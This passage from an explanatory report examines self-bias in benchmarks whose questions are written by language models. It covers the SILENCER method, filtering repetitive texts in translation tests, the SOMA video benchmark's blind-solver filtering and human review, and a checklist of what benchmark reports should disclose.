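Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, SILENCER raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and reduced self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation.

Combining the tests accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, and much of that effect is dilution. If a model has a self-bias of 0.10 on its own test and none on the others, combining three tests equally would leave 0.033, and combining seven would leave 0.014. The measured values were 0.031 and 0.008. A contributor still gets some questions that suit it, which puts models from families that contributed nothing at a disadvantage. That disadvantage seems small here, because the reference models included nine that wrote no questions.

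Key calibration alone reduced self-bias by only 8%, although Yuan and colleagues had attributed about two-thirds of self-bias in mathematics to wrong keys. One likely reason is that the model that wrote the key makes the final decision and usually keeps its mistakes. As judged by o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and it fell slightly for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Letting a model from another family decide might work better, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

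Weighting the tests worked modestly better than mixing them equally, but it relies on the majority being right. If six generators leave out hard questions and the seventh includes them, the seventh test may rank models differently and receive less weight as a result. SILENCER therefore corrects well for differences between generators but could worsen a skew they share. With only three generators, the weights poorly indicated which tests had the least self-bias. The correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.95 for seven generators.

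### Keeping the least repetitive texts

Xu and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in their translation experiments, where each model's texts tended to resemble one another. They measured how many short sequences of characters each text shared with the five most similar texts by the same model. They then kept the 50 texts out of 200 that overlapped least with the others. The independent program MetricX again scored the translations.

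| Texts kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most similar | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 50 at random | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 50 least similar | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The figures show how many places each model gained on its own texts. Compared with choosing texts at random, filtering removed roughly a fifth of the advantage for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and all of Claude's, which was small. Filtering requires generating four times as many texts as the test needs. When the models also judged the translations, filtering no longer made a significant difference for GPT-4.1, which is another reason to replace the judge first.

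Filtering by wording could also change how hard the test is, since unusual texts may be harder to translate. Xu and colleagues suggest having another model paraphrase the texts to hide the writer's style, but warn that this could introduce the paraphraser's own biases. SILENCER spreads that risk by choosing the paraphraser at random.

### SOMA: templates, blind solvers and human review

*SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi et al., 2026) tests how well models understand body movement in first-person video. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote most of the questions and also took the test. To limit self-bias, the researchers gave it fixed templates and had it draw both the correct answers and the wrong options from existing descriptions of the videos.

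The next step was meant to remove questions that models could answer without watching. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three other models saw only the text of each multiple-choice question. The researchers removed every question that at least two of the four got right, which eliminated 1,801 of 3,928 questions, or 46%.

Luck may account for many of those removals. If four solvers guess at random and independently among four options, at least two will be right 26% of the time, even on good questions. The remaining questions also tend to be ones the solvers guessed wrong. If the solvers were guessing at random, one that repeated its guesses on those questions would score 14% instead of 25%. The filter was meant to cancel the generator's advantage, but it could therefore put the generator at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 34.8% on the finished test, compared with 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which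 wasn't one of the solvers. Pro is the stronger model anyway, so the filter explains at most part of the gap. Repeating the blind test with the options in a different order would have separated real clues from lucky guesses.

A person then reviewed the remaining 2,127 questions alongside the video and a 3D reconstruction of the body, accepting 945, changing 586 and deleting 596. More than half of the questions that had passed the automated steps needed changing or removing, even though their answers came from human descriptions. This is strong evidence that templates and source data don't replace human review. The final test has 1,632 questions, including 101 counting questions that the researchers wrote by hand because the descriptions didn't give reliable counts.

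Measuring human performance also took a lot of work. Five people who hadn't worked on the questions each answered all of them, spending 465 hours in total. They averaged 68.5%, while the best model scored 50.0%. The human score shows that models can still improve on the test, which agreement among models couldn't have shown.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

A reader can't judge these skews from a final score and a set of questions. Even a developer who keeps the questions private can report:

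- **The models involved.** Name every model that wrote, reworded, checked, filtered or graded anything, with its version and prompts, and mark those that also took the test or have relatives that did.
- **What the process removed.** Give the number of questions before and after each step, broken down by measured difficulty where possible, along with models' scores at each stage.
- **Where the keys came from.** Report the error rate in a random sample and, separately, among questions that no model solved. State how many people reviewed each question and how often they flagged the same ones.
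- **Who found the questions hard.** Show the difficulty distribution for a named group of test-takers, the largest gaps in it and the number of questions that everyone or no one solved. Zheng and colleagues also recommend reporting discrimination together with the share of rejected questions, so that flawed questions don't pass for hard ones.
- **How the grading worked.** Give the mix of question formats and the share of responses that a program graded, as opposed to a model.
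- **Each generator's effect on the ranking.** Publish the full table of generators and test-takers, or at least each model's score without its own family's questions, and results on anchor items if there are any.
- **How firm the ranking is.** Include standard errors, any weights and the effective number of questions. For models within a point or so of each other, report whether their order survives a different selection of questions.
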